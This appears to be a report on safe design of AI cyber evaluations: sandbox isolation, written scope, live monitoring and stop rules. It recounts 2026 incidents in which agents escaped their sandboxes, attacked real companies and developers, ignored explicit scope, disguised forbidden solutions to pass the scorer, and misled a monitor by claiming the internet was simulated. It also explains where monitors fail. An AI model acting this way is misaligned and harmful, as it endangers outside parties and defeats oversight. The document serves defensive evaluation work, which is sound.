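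They also leave different gaps. AISI's axes are tooling, host and network, with no separate axis for credentials or communication between agents. Anthropic's August practices cover API keys but not keeping simultaneous runs apart. OpenAI had its red team look for communication between tasks, among other things, probably because of what had happened on its message board.

### Checking that the environment is sealed

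The incidents at Irregular happened because nobody checked whether the environment matched its intended configuration. Before the agent starts, an evaluator can take a few seconds to run a command inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside address, and confirm that it fails. This check would have exposed the open connection at Irregular, though it would not have found the flaws in OpenAI's package server.

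Anthropic asks its partners to test the sandbox with the model they are about to evaluate. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and it runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic wants partners to spend a long time on this testing before the first run.

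The model under test is a sensible choice for trying to escape the sandbox, because the sandbox has to withstand that model's skill. But the model may not try as hard in a short, supervised exercise as it will on its 500th attempt at a difficult task, so a successful escape is much more informative than a failed one.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents a benchmark, released in March 2026, for running such tests. It puts the container that the agent is supposed to escape inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that succeeds is still cut off from real infrastructure. The 18 scenarios cover the software that manages containers, the software that runs them, and the kernel. AISI published only scenarios based on known kinds of flaws and kept a private set for its own evaluations.

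Tests by AISI and OpenAI show that strong models can, when told to, reliably escape sandboxes that have common configuration mistakes, and can sometimes find flaws in hardened ones.

Configuration mistakes seem to be more common in practice than sandbox escapes. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations run in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. In September, Anthropic reported that all four of its serious incidents came from a partner's environments that were supposed to be offline.

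A test environment may also lose its isolation over time, or become unsafe if it is connected to the internet. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so a company name that was fictional when the test was written may later belong to a real business. It wants evaluators to recheck each environment before every run. It also plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which could prevent misunderstandings like the one with Anthropic.

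An evaluator who logs the network settings of every run can also look up later which runs had internet access. Anthropic's first search missed a group of these runs, and such records would make that mistake less likely.

### How much realism needs the internet

Irregular argues for keeping some access, calling controlled internet access "at times critical" to a realistic evaluation because real attackers rely on the internet. Without it, the evaluator may underestimate what criminals could do with the model after release, and the developer could then ship it with safeguards that are too weak. On this view, the risk of connecting the model to the internet during a few thousand runs may be worth taking to avoid a worse mistake in a product with millions of users.

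This argument is weaker for some uses of the internet than for others. Attackers use it to download tools, look things up, rent servers and reach people. An evaluator can supply the tools and much of the reading material offline. Rented servers are harder to replace, but a cyber range can include machines that serve the same purpose. Cutting the connection also stops the agent from reaching people, but this loses no legitimate measurement, because no evaluator could justify letting an agent deceive strangers to make a score more accurate.

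Internet access can also make a score less valid. An agent might find a published solution to its task, and the evaluator would then be measuring the agent's ability to search.

Irregular does not say how much fidelity a test loses offline, but an evaluator could estimate this from transcripts of earlier runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeeded with internet access, and 24 of those 60 used it. If 20 of the 24 only downloaded standard tools, the evaluator could install those tools in advance and expect the runs to succeed offline. Only the other four successes would be in doubt, so the offline score would probably be no lower than about 56. If most of the successful runs had needed live services, Irregular's argument would be much stronger.

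Security experts took nearly the opposite position after the Hugging Face breach. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that they think models with the strongest cyber abilities may need air-gapped testing, with no outside network connection, because ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough after OpenAI's agents got past them.

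An air gap would be the strongest protection, but the model's servers would have to be behind it too. A developer could arrange that for its own tests at some cost. An outside evaluator that reaches a pre-release model through the developer's API could not, unless the developer handed over the weights or let the evaluator work inside the developer's facility. Another obstacle is that OpenAI still needs some connections to run and monitor its tests.

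Between an open connection and an air gap, evaluators have several options.

| Option | What the score may miss | Work for the evaluator | Who or what remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Little, though published answers may inflate it | Little to set up, a great deal to watch | Anyone online |
| Approved destinations only | Tools and information from elsewhere | Choosing, enforcing and updating the list | The approved sites and their users |
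| Cached web | Recent pages and anything interactive | Saving and refreshing the copy | Internal systems, if the cache is badly isolated |
| Offline replica | Whatever its builders left out | Building and maintaining every imitation service | Internal systems, if the replica is badly isolated |
| No connection, tools installed in advance | Tools and information that nobody predicted | Working out what a capable agent might need | Internal systems, if the sandbox fails |

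Limiting an agent to approved sites is probably the easiest improvement on open access, but a list of addresses is not enough. GitHub is an obvious place to get tools, and it is also where AISI's agent approached a real maintainer. Evaluators would have to allow downloads from such a site while blocking logins, messages and uploads. They would also have to enforce these limits at the network level, because Claude bypassed limits that existed only in its web-fetching tool.

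A **cached web** solves the problem of strangers almost completely, since a saved page cannot run an agent's code or answer its messages. It suits tasks in which the agent mostly reads. But a cache that thousands of agents use is a shared service, and it has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's package server if agents can write to it or make it fetch missing pages from the live web.

An **offline replica** can be interactive. The evaluator might build an imitation code-hosting site, a package registry and a few company websites, and let the agent attack them. This preserves the most realism without endangering anyone outside, but it takes the most work, and an agent may notice that the imitation sites are sparse or never change. Noticing this matters less in a test of skill than in a test of behaviour.

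The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Irregular defends only controlled access and concedes that even this may let models go beyond their containment. Its own incidents are poor evidence either way, because the connection was open by mistake. AISI's incident is better evidence against open access, but it does not show that a download-only connection would have failed. AISI and Anthropic still allow internet access in some cyber tests if someone can justify it. Irregular plans to publish a white paper on evaluation practice that includes standards for internet access.

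OpenAI says its new isolation requirements took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one at a time. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

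A company of OpenAI's size can tolerate such delays. Irregular usually has two or three days, which leaves little time to build a replica, let alone to have a new model attack the sandbox at length beforehand. Developers who want that level of care from outside evaluators will have to give them access earlier or wait longer for the results.

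## Written scope and solvable tasks

A sealed network limits where an agent can go, but the task affects whether the agent tries to leave. Evaluators write the tasks, so they can use them as a control. This takes little work, since they only need to state the scope in a few sentences of the prompt and check, before the first run, that an agent can solve the task within that scope.

### How an impossible task pushes an agent out of scope

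Some flaws in ExploitGym cannot lead to a working attack. METR describes one such task, given to the agent that started the main message board at OpenAI. The target program discarded the output of the flawed code, so the agent could not use the flaw to get the flag. After hours of work, the agent concluded that the task was impossible and used its first message to ask other agents for ideas.

A human contractor in that position would call the client, but an agent in an automated run usually has nobody to call. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Once an agent has tried the legitimate approaches, it uses the rest of its budget on illegitimate ones. If the task is solvable, the agent often finishes before reaching that point.

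Of the ExploitGym tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model has solved, and 7% were among the 700 that at least one model has. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 ≈ 0.47, compared with 7/700 = 0.01).

An unsolved task may still be solvable, though. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's developers that agents cannot exploit 30–40% of the target programs through the intended flaw. If the same share applied to tasks, 270 to 360 would be impossible, which is more than OpenAI's 198. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's configuration did not check how an agent got its flag, so some tasks counted as solved may have been solved without the intended flaw. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, which by itself made them more likely to find the board. The factor of 47 therefore reflects difficulty and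 running time as well as impossibility.

AISI accidentally made a solvable task look impossible. Its two ranges were versions of the same exercise. The agent starts inside the target network in the easier version and has to break in first in the harder one, according to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), an analysis from the security company NeuralTrust. In several runs of the harder version, the prompt wrongly listed the real entry point as out of scope, which left the agent no permitted way in. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) adds that these runs had received the easier version's instructions, and quotes a line from AISI's prompt, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Such encouragement is normal in a capability test, but it is bad advice for an agent that has no permitted way in.

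AISI also saw agents overstep in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not explain every case. Correcting it would have removed one source of pressure but left others, including a hard task and an open connection.

### Instructions and claims

Anthropic's August practices require every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. They also require evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

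The wording matters most when the set-up contains a mistake, as happened at Irregular. Suppose an agent reads that it has no internet access and then gets a reply from a website. Either the prompt is wrong or the website is part of a simulation. If the agent starts out 99% confident in the prompt, the odds that the website is on the real internet are 1 to 99. Evidence that is 20 times likelier on the real internet than in a simulation would raise those odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%. Even a careful reasoner would conclude that the website is probably fake, and the agent has no instruction against attacking fake websites.

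An instruction doesn't depend on this reasoning. "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the connection is open, so an agent that gets a reply from outside can detect that it has violated the instruction.

Anthropic also found biased reasoning in its models, so honest confusion is only a partial explanation. A model inclined to continue can use a false claim as an excuse, and it can find other excuses too. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI's agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" but apparently decided that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise. A good prompt therefore also needs to include instructions for what the agent should do when it is unsure.

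During long runs, agents periodically summarise their earlier work to save space. Pignati reports that AISI found this could turn a suspicion that someone was real into a false certainty that they were simulated. Summaries could also lose the written scope, and evaluators could reduce that risk by having the harness repeat the scope word for word after every summary.

### Rewriting a vague prompt

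The following invented prompt combines the false claim at Irregular with the gaps in AISI's instructions:

> You are a cybersecurity expert in a capture-the-flag contest. Break into [company name] and retrieve the flag from its database. You do not have internet access. Keep trying if your first approach fails.

A scoped version could read:

> Break into the network at 10.20.0.0/16 and retrieve the flag from its database. You may scan, attack and change any machine in that range. Outside it, you may connect only to the package mirror at 10.30.0.5, and only to download software. Do not contact people, create online accounts, or use passwords or keys that you find outside the range. These rules apply even if an outside system has the same name as the target. If you are unsure whether something is in scope, treat it as real and leave it alone. Keep trying different methods within these rules.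 If you cannot reach the flag without breaking them, run the "report" command, explain what is blocking you and stop. We count a report as a valid result.

The scoped prompt identifies the target by address. Addresses beginning with 10 are reserved for private networks, so no company can have one on the public internet, but a real company could share the simulated company's name. The prompt also prohibits everything outside the address range, because listing the right targets is not enough. Irregular gave its models the simulated company's internal addresses, and in a handful of runs they still targeted the real company.

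The rule about contacting people fills a gap in AISI's prompt. Social engineering (manipulating people to get access) is a normal part of professional attack work, so an agent playing an expert attacker could assume it was allowed. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says the agent clearly went beyond its assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". AISI concedes in its technical report that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour.

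Schneier doubts that better wording can solve the problem in general, because models understand context poorly and can fulfill requests in ways users didn't intend. The article mentions an agent in Australia that hacked a gym's booking system and removed somebody else's reservation because its user wanted a place in an early class. Few people would think to prohibit that, which is a good reason to list what the agent may do and rule out the rest, as the scoped prompt does for addresses. The prompt's rules on conduct are still a list of prohibitions, and somebody will eventually find an omission.

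### Checking tasks and names

The most reliable way to show that a task is solvable is to have a person or a script complete it by the intended route in the real environment, doing only what the prompt permits. This would have exposed AISI's error at the first step. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

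A task can also break during a run. For example, the target given to Anthropic's unreleased model shut down after 24 hours. The harness should therefore keep checking that the target is running, particularly in evaluations that last longer than a day.

Checking that every task can be solved is much harder for a benchmark like ExploitGym, because proving that a flaw is exploitable generally means exploiting it, and evaluators want some tasks that nobody has solved yet. Dropping the 198 tasks that no model has solved would leave the ranking unchanged, since every model's percentage would rise by the same factor. GPT-5.5's 120 successes, for example, would go from 13% of 898 tasks to 17% of 700. But the evaluator would then miss the first model able to solve one of the dropped tasks, which is the kind of advance a capability evaluation is meant to detect. A reasonable compromise is to run the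 doubtful tasks separately, with smaller budgets and the strictest isolation. Evaluators who build their own ranges can avoid the problem by planting flaws that they have already exploited.

Names also need to be checked, for similar matches as well as exact ones. In one of Irregular's cases, a model went to a different site with a similar name and found credentials there.

The coincidences at AISI were looser still. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent searched GitHub for names from the fictional environment and found a project whose name contained one of its keywords. Activity around that project led it to another developer, whose public email address shared a term with the range's domain records. The agent concluded that both developers were part of the exercise. To catch such matches, an evaluator would have to search code-hosting sites as well as registered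 domains for every machine name, username and project name in the range.

No search will find every partial match, so it helps to choose names that are hard to confuse with real ones. Internet standards reserve the endings ".test" and ".example", so nobody can register a public domain under either, but they make a simulation look artificial. An evaluator who wants a realistic address can register the domain and keep it, which prevents a real business from taking it later.

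### Giving the agent a way to stop

Even careful checks will miss some broken tasks, and an agent's safest response to one is to report it and stop. In its August practices, Anthropic asks for a stop-and-report instruction when a model tests its own sandbox, but not for ordinary evaluation tasks. To follow the instruction, the agent also needs a working way to exit, which the model in Anthropic's January incident lacked.

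Training often teaches the opposite habit. If a model is rewarded only for producing the answer, it earns nothing by giving up but can sometimes earn full marks by cheating. Developers try to remove training tasks that reward cheating, but it is difficult to catch them all. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to guarantee that every training problem is solvable as intended. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

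A developer can change the incentive by rewarding accurate reports. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a report earns r if the task really is broken, but nothing if it is not. Let q be the agent's estimate of the chance that the task is broken, and p its chance of earning the full reward by continuing, honestly or otherwise. Reporting then pays better when

q × r > p

If reports earn no reward, r is zero and the agent should never stop. If r is 0.5, an agent that is 90% sure its task is broken expects 0.45 from reporting, so it should stop unless its chance of success is higher than that. An agent that is only 20% sure expects 0.10 and should keep going if it has a 30% chance of solving the task. To reward reports correctly, the developer has to know which tasks are broken, so it would need to include some broken tasks deliberately.

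Models may also learn to exploit a reward for reporting broken tasks. If the reward is badly tuned, it could teach a model to call every hard task broken. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about their potential failures, but has not published results for broken tasks.

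Early stopping would also lower capability scores, as it probably did for Claude Opus 4.7 on ExploitGym. Evaluators can limit this loss by counting reports separately from failures and rerunning the reported tasks they know are solvable.

### Hints and disobedience

Some fixes tell the agent that a flaw is exploitable, which a real attacker would not know in advance. Working this out is part of an attacker's skill, so telling the agent makes the task easier, and a model that tends to quit early would probably score higher. If the assurance is false, it could also make misconduct more likely, because an agent that is sure a solution exists and finds none within its scope has a reason to look outside it. The scoped prompt avoids this by telling the agent what to do if it cannot find a permitted route, without saying whether one exists.

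A list of targets can also be a hint, since an agent given three addresses can tell that it need not look for a fourth machine. Listing a block of addresses, most of them unused, reveals much less. Where a hint is unavoidable, the evaluator can run some tasks with and without it in a sealed environment and measure the difference in results.

The more serious objection is that a written boundary protects outsiders only if the model obeys it. Pignati advises readers to treat stated scope "as a hope, not a control", and Chaos Labs also wants technical limits instead of wording the model must interpret. The behavior of OpenAI's agents is strong evidence for this view. Their instructions allowed them to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". METR found that such awareness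 very rarely stopped the agents.

The agents put great effort into making forbidden solutions look legitimate to the scorer, and the instructions may have made this worse by presenting the boundary as a condition for passing. A plain prohibition, separate from the scoring, might give them less reason to do that.

Boundaries still had some effect. METR describes one agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part, and a case in which agents did not email a researcher for access to a dataset because of ethical concerns. The forceful prohibition in Anthropic's replays stopped Opus 4.7 completely, whereas Mythos 5 usually ignored the stated scope in a simulated exercise that it could not solve while staying in scope. The models and set-ups differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with agents being more likely to respect a boundary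 when they can succeed within it. If so, checking that tasks can be solved within the written scope also makes agents more likely to follow it.

A written scope is useful even if the agent ignores it, because anyone judging whether a run has gone wrong needs to know what the agent was allowed to do. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to give the scope to the monitor as well as the agent.

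## Monitoring evaluations while they run

Once the scope is written down, a monitor can compare the agent's actions with it. In the 2026 runs that reached real companies, no monitor made that comparison while the agents worked.

### What a monitor can watch

A monitor is usually another AI model or a set of fixed rules. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists what it can observe: the agent's prompt, actions, final output, internal activations and written reasoning (its chain of thought). Whoever runs the evaluation can also watch network traffic. For catching an agent that leaves its scope, these four signals matter most:

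| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool actions | Commands, file changes and web requests | In a cyber test, permitted and forbidden actions look alike | Whoever runs the harness |
| Written reasoning | Plans and doubts, often before the agent acts | May not match how the model really reached its decision | The developer, and evaluators it shares the reasoning with |
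| Activations | Patterns that tend to accompany misconduct | A match is only a hint and needs a further check | Whoever runs the model |
| Network traffic | Where data goes, even if the transcript omits it | Says little about purpose, and encryption often hides the content | Whoever runs the network |

When an outside evaluator tests a model through the developer's API, neither party can monitor everything alone. The evaluator can monitor the harness and the network but not the model's activations. The developer has access to the activations but may know little about the network, as Anthropic found with Irregular.

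Access to an agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But Anthropic found an exception when it ran its offline monitor, which reviews runs after they finish, on the transcripts of its own incidents. The monitor is Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look mainly for sabotage, followed by a filter. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

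The monitor flagged the unreleased research model's run only where the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The commands and results alone triggered no flags. An evaluator could therefore run a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and follow up if either version raises a flag. This would roughly double the compute needed for the check and add false alarms.

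Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what they are doing, so monitors that depend on it may catch less in future. Agents may also falsify records of their work, which is a good reason to log their actions and traffic somewhere they cannot write to.

### Reviewing, alerting and blocking

A reviewer who reads the transcript after a run can identify victims and warn them, but cannot stop the agent's actions. A live monitor can alert a person during the run. A blocking monitor checks each action before the agent's tools carry it out.

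How much this matters depends on how fast the harm occurs. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitor flagging a problem. The agents' spread through Hugging Face took most of 13 hours, so an alert half an hour in would have been very useful. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for less than an hour, so an alert might have arrived after most of the installations. A monitor that blocked the upload would have prevented them all.

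But a blocking monitor has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far. Opening a GitHub account looks fairly harmless until the agent uses it to pressure a maintainer. A reviewer who has the whole transcript can see what the account was for. Evaluators therefore need both kinds of monitoring, even if the blocking works well.

### Who was watching before July 2026

By July, OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on what it calls "a significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use. The ExploitGym evaluations had only general security monitoring. This detected the agents' network scan on 27 June, but scans are ordinary in cyber evaluations, and the agents' plans were in their chain of thought, which OpenAI was not monitoring.

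For most of its evaluations, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of finished transcripts, which is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample of the roughly 141,000 transcripts in its first search would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six bad runs (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

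Monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents was also incomplete. According to ai.rud.is (2026), in a reading of the company's August risk report, roughly half of the text these agents processed went through the monitor at some point. After a filter removed false positives, researchers reviewed about 50 runs a week by hand.

AISI had no monitor built for its evaluation. The traffic that alerted its security team went through Tor, an anonymity network the agent was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. Without those restrictions, the agent might not have needed Tor, and AISI might have taken longer to notice what the agent was doing.

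Another limitation of general security monitoring, Irregular points out, is that most systems are built to protect an organisation from outsiders, and sometimes from its own staff. Evaluators need tools that protect people outside the organisation from an automated attacker inside it, and few exist.

### OpenAI's staged monitor

OpenAI described the replacement on 18 August. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activations at every token it writes. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power as the case escalates. The investigators check the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

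By October the system had four automated layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026):

1. Activation probes
2. A model-based reviewer
3. An investigative agent
4. An automated investigation

Humans then respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red teams try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. Its *Control Room*, a central system for tracking and stopping research workloads, works with the monitors.

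OpenAI requires monitoring of training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. Because the requirement depends on the model's ability, it covers spreadsheet tasks as well as cyber exercises. That is sensible, since the first signs of trouble at OpenAI came from tasks unrelated to hacking. The rule leaves out weaker models, though one with open internet access could still do some damage.

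OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run the model) being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, monitoring an evaluation that used $100,000 of inference would add about $20,000.

Monitoring in stages keeps the cost down. Suppose a thorough investigation costs as much as the run. Investigating every run would double the total cost, but investigating only the 1% that a cheap classifier flags would add 1%, plus the cost of the classifier. However, the better investigators never see a run that the classifier misses, so the classifier has to flag too many runs rather than too few.

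OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the page would have come by 10 July, the day an agent found the working credentials.

This is plausible because so many agents were misbehaving. A monitor with a 10% chance of catching each agent would have had a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of the first 50 on the message board (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), if its misses were independent. The same monitor would have had only a 10% chance of catching a lone agent, such as Mythos 5 in the PyPI incident.

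But the estimate was made with hindsight. OpenAI identifies the trigger only as "the initial relevant activity". It also tuned its monitors to the behaviour in the incident when it reviewed old transcripts, and it is unclear how much of that tuning went into the deployed system. The estimate also lacks a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff every hour would also have paged them before the breach, but they would probably have learned to ignore it. Responders had already traced agents to an improvised message board on 27 June and let the run continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if they had reacted differently.

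OpenAI is also extending its ordinary security monitoring. It is adding sensors on host machines, a common baseline for network and account activity across its research environments, and automated probes that check whether the controls still work.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic's blocking classifier for internal evaluations is narrower than OpenAI's system because it checks only for probing, escapes and unexpected internet access. It therefore suits a sealed evaluation better than one like AISI's, which deliberately allows internet access.

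Anthropic asks outside partners for broader monitoring. The partners' monitors, which can be AI models or sets of rules, should continuously cover the model's thinking, actions and network activity.

Anthropic also built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments, but had to modify it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. This problem barely arises in an evaluation, because the model learns nothing from being blocked. An evaluator can therefore use a stricter monitor than a training team, as long as nobody later trains on the results.

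Anthropic has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, so the company now runs another classifier over internal API use, instructed to look for similar incidents.

The real-time monitoring AISI announced in August should have far fewer runs to cover than a monitor at Irregular would. The July exercise had 122 runs, so staff could have checked every alert by hand even if the monitor had flagged a quarter of the runs.

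### Why cyber tests set off false alarms

An agent's legitimate work in a cyber test consists of attacks, so most monitoring tools flag it. Irregular says that models also try many things, some of them unexpected, so nobody can list the normal behaviour in advance. The logs are too large for people to read in full, although Irregular thinks some manual review is still necessary.

The rarity of real incidents makes this worse. Let p be the share of runs that go badly wrong, c the chance that the monitor catches a bad run, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm on a good one. The share of alarms that are real is then

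(p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Irregular puts p below 1 in 10,000 for its advanced simulations. The table sets p at 1 in 10,000 and assumes a perfect catch rate, so its figures are somewhat generous.

| False-alarm rate per good run | False alarms in 10,000 runs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 9% |
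| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A monitor that correctly clears 99% of good runs would still raise 99 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm took half an hour to review, 100 alarms would take staff 50 hours, and Irregular usually has two or three days for the whole test. After dismissing 60 false alarms, staff may well dismiss the real one too.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate per run is hard to achieve, because a monitor that checks every action has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it raises one on 1 action in 1,000. Over a run of 500 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Over 1,000 actions, it is 63%. To keep the rate at 1% for a 500-action run, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 1 action in 50,000.

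False alarms also affect the measurement. If every alarm ends the run, long runs are the most likely to be cut short. Agents tend to work longest on the hardest tasks, so the evaluator would underestimate the model on those tasks, where its limits are most interesting. Rerunning the interrupted attempts helps if the false alarms are random, but not if the task itself keeps triggering them.

One remedy is to tell the monitor more about the exercise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI models to look for cheating in finished transcripts. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly on capture-the-flag tasks, but became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. Clearer rules in the agents' prompts also reduced false alarms.

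CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much and then reduced the false positives, because it considered missed cases the greater risk. It also combined the verdicts of several models, so the results depended less on one model's occasional mistakes. These methods should also work for live monitoring, though each extra reviewer adds cost and delay.

A staged system like OpenAI's can also reduce the number of alarms that reach people. Suppose a lightweight classifier flags one bad run and 100 good ones, and a more careful reviewer dismisses 95 of the good ones. Staff then have six alarms to check, one of them real. This assumes that the reviewer keeps the real alarm, but it could dismiss that one too if the agent's reasoning misleads it, as Mythos 5's misled Anthropic's monitor.

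The most dependable alarms do not require judging the agent's purpose. In a sealed environment, any successful connection to a public address is a violation, so a rule can detect it with almost no false alarms. AISI's monitor could not have used such a rule in July, because connections to the public internet were allowed and somebody had to work out what each one was for.

OpenAI is also adding decoys that act as tripwires. A typical one is a fake password that opens nothing, so anyone who tries to use it has gone somewhere they shouldn't. In a cyber evaluation, the decoy has to be outside the practice range, because stealing passwords inside the range is part of the task.

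### Searching finished transcripts

Live monitoring cannot help with past runs, so evaluators have to search the old transcripts. To disclose any incidents quickly, Anthropic used AI agents for its first search in July, but they missed the transcripts that contained the January incident.

For the second search, Anthropic stopped trying to guess which evaluations had been online and covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team and the logs of subagents (agents that work for another agent). It first scanned them for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review.

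Anthropic needed AI for this because there were too many transcripts for people to review. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work, and some transcripts cover more than a day of activity. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem at this scale. If Claude had wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000, people would have had 920 to check.

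The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is moderately reassuring. Missing any of the four would have shown that the search was inadequate, but Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like, and a different kind of misconduct might be harder to recognise. The initial scan would also have missed any run whose transcript contained no visible address.

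OpenAI's retrospective review of millions of training and evaluation runs has the same weakness. Tuning the monitors with hindsight made them better at finding more cases like the Hugging Face breach, which let OpenAI trace the behaviour back through training. The review is weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong.

AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. The Next Web doubts that many developers could match Anthropic's search. A small evaluator probably couldn't afford a search like that, but it also has far fewer transcripts. If it recorded which runs had internet access, it can start by having a model check every transcript from those runs.

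## When and how an evaluation is stopped

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it, but they let the run continue. With a stop rule, an evaluator makes that decision in advance, when nobody is hoping to finish a run. A complete rule has five parts:

- The *trigger* is the event that sets the rule off, such as a connection from a sealed sandbox to a public address.
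- The *authority* is the person or system that decides to stop.
- The *speed* is the time between the trigger and the agent's last action.
- The *extent* is how much stops, which can be one action, one run, a batch of runs or all use of the model.
- The *restart test* is what somebody has to show before the work resumes.

The table compares the first four parts in rules from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with what AISI's staff did on 28 July.

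| Rule or response | Trigger | Who or what decides | Speed | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | A top-priority alert that staff cannot show to be false | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes from the page | The activity behind the alert |
| OpenAI's Control Room, November 2026 | An order to stop or pause a job | A monitor or staff, depending on the risk | At most 35 seconds from the order | The job's model output |
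| Anthropic, internal evaluations, August 2026 | Aggressive probing, an escape attempt or unexpected internet access | A classifier | Before the action runs | The action and the task |
| Anthropic, outside partners, August 2026 | A run that leaves its written scope | The partner's monitor | During the run | The exercise |
| AISI's response, 28 July 2026 | Data leaving a test machine | Staff | Within an hour of the alert | All the runs, with the machines isolated |

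OpenAI's August rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages three teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Nobody could have shown that on 27 June, because agents were using the package server as a way into other systems. The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 UTC. Staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets. Responders actually began stopping runs at 17:37. But the rule covers only the most serious alerts, and a network scan during a hacking exercise might have received a lower rating.

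OpenAI is also introducing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It makes sense to let many people stop a run and only a few restart it, since an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a premature restart. An outside evaluation needs someone with this authority on each side, because the developer can cut off the model and the evaluator can shut down the environment. Each side can act only on what it knows, though. AISI ended its runs on 28 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 3 August that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone out of scope in one run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken most of the out-of-scope actions.

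Anthropic's classifier acts fastest, but it ends only one task, and a person then decides whether to stop the rest. If it has found an unexpected internet connection, the fault is probably in the environment, so ending one run in a batch of 1,000 could leave the other 999 agents with internet access. AISI's staff took longer but stopped everything. Even stopping a whole batch may not be enough if its agents have left material behind for others, as happened at OpenAI before the takeover on 19 July.

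### How Control Room stops a job

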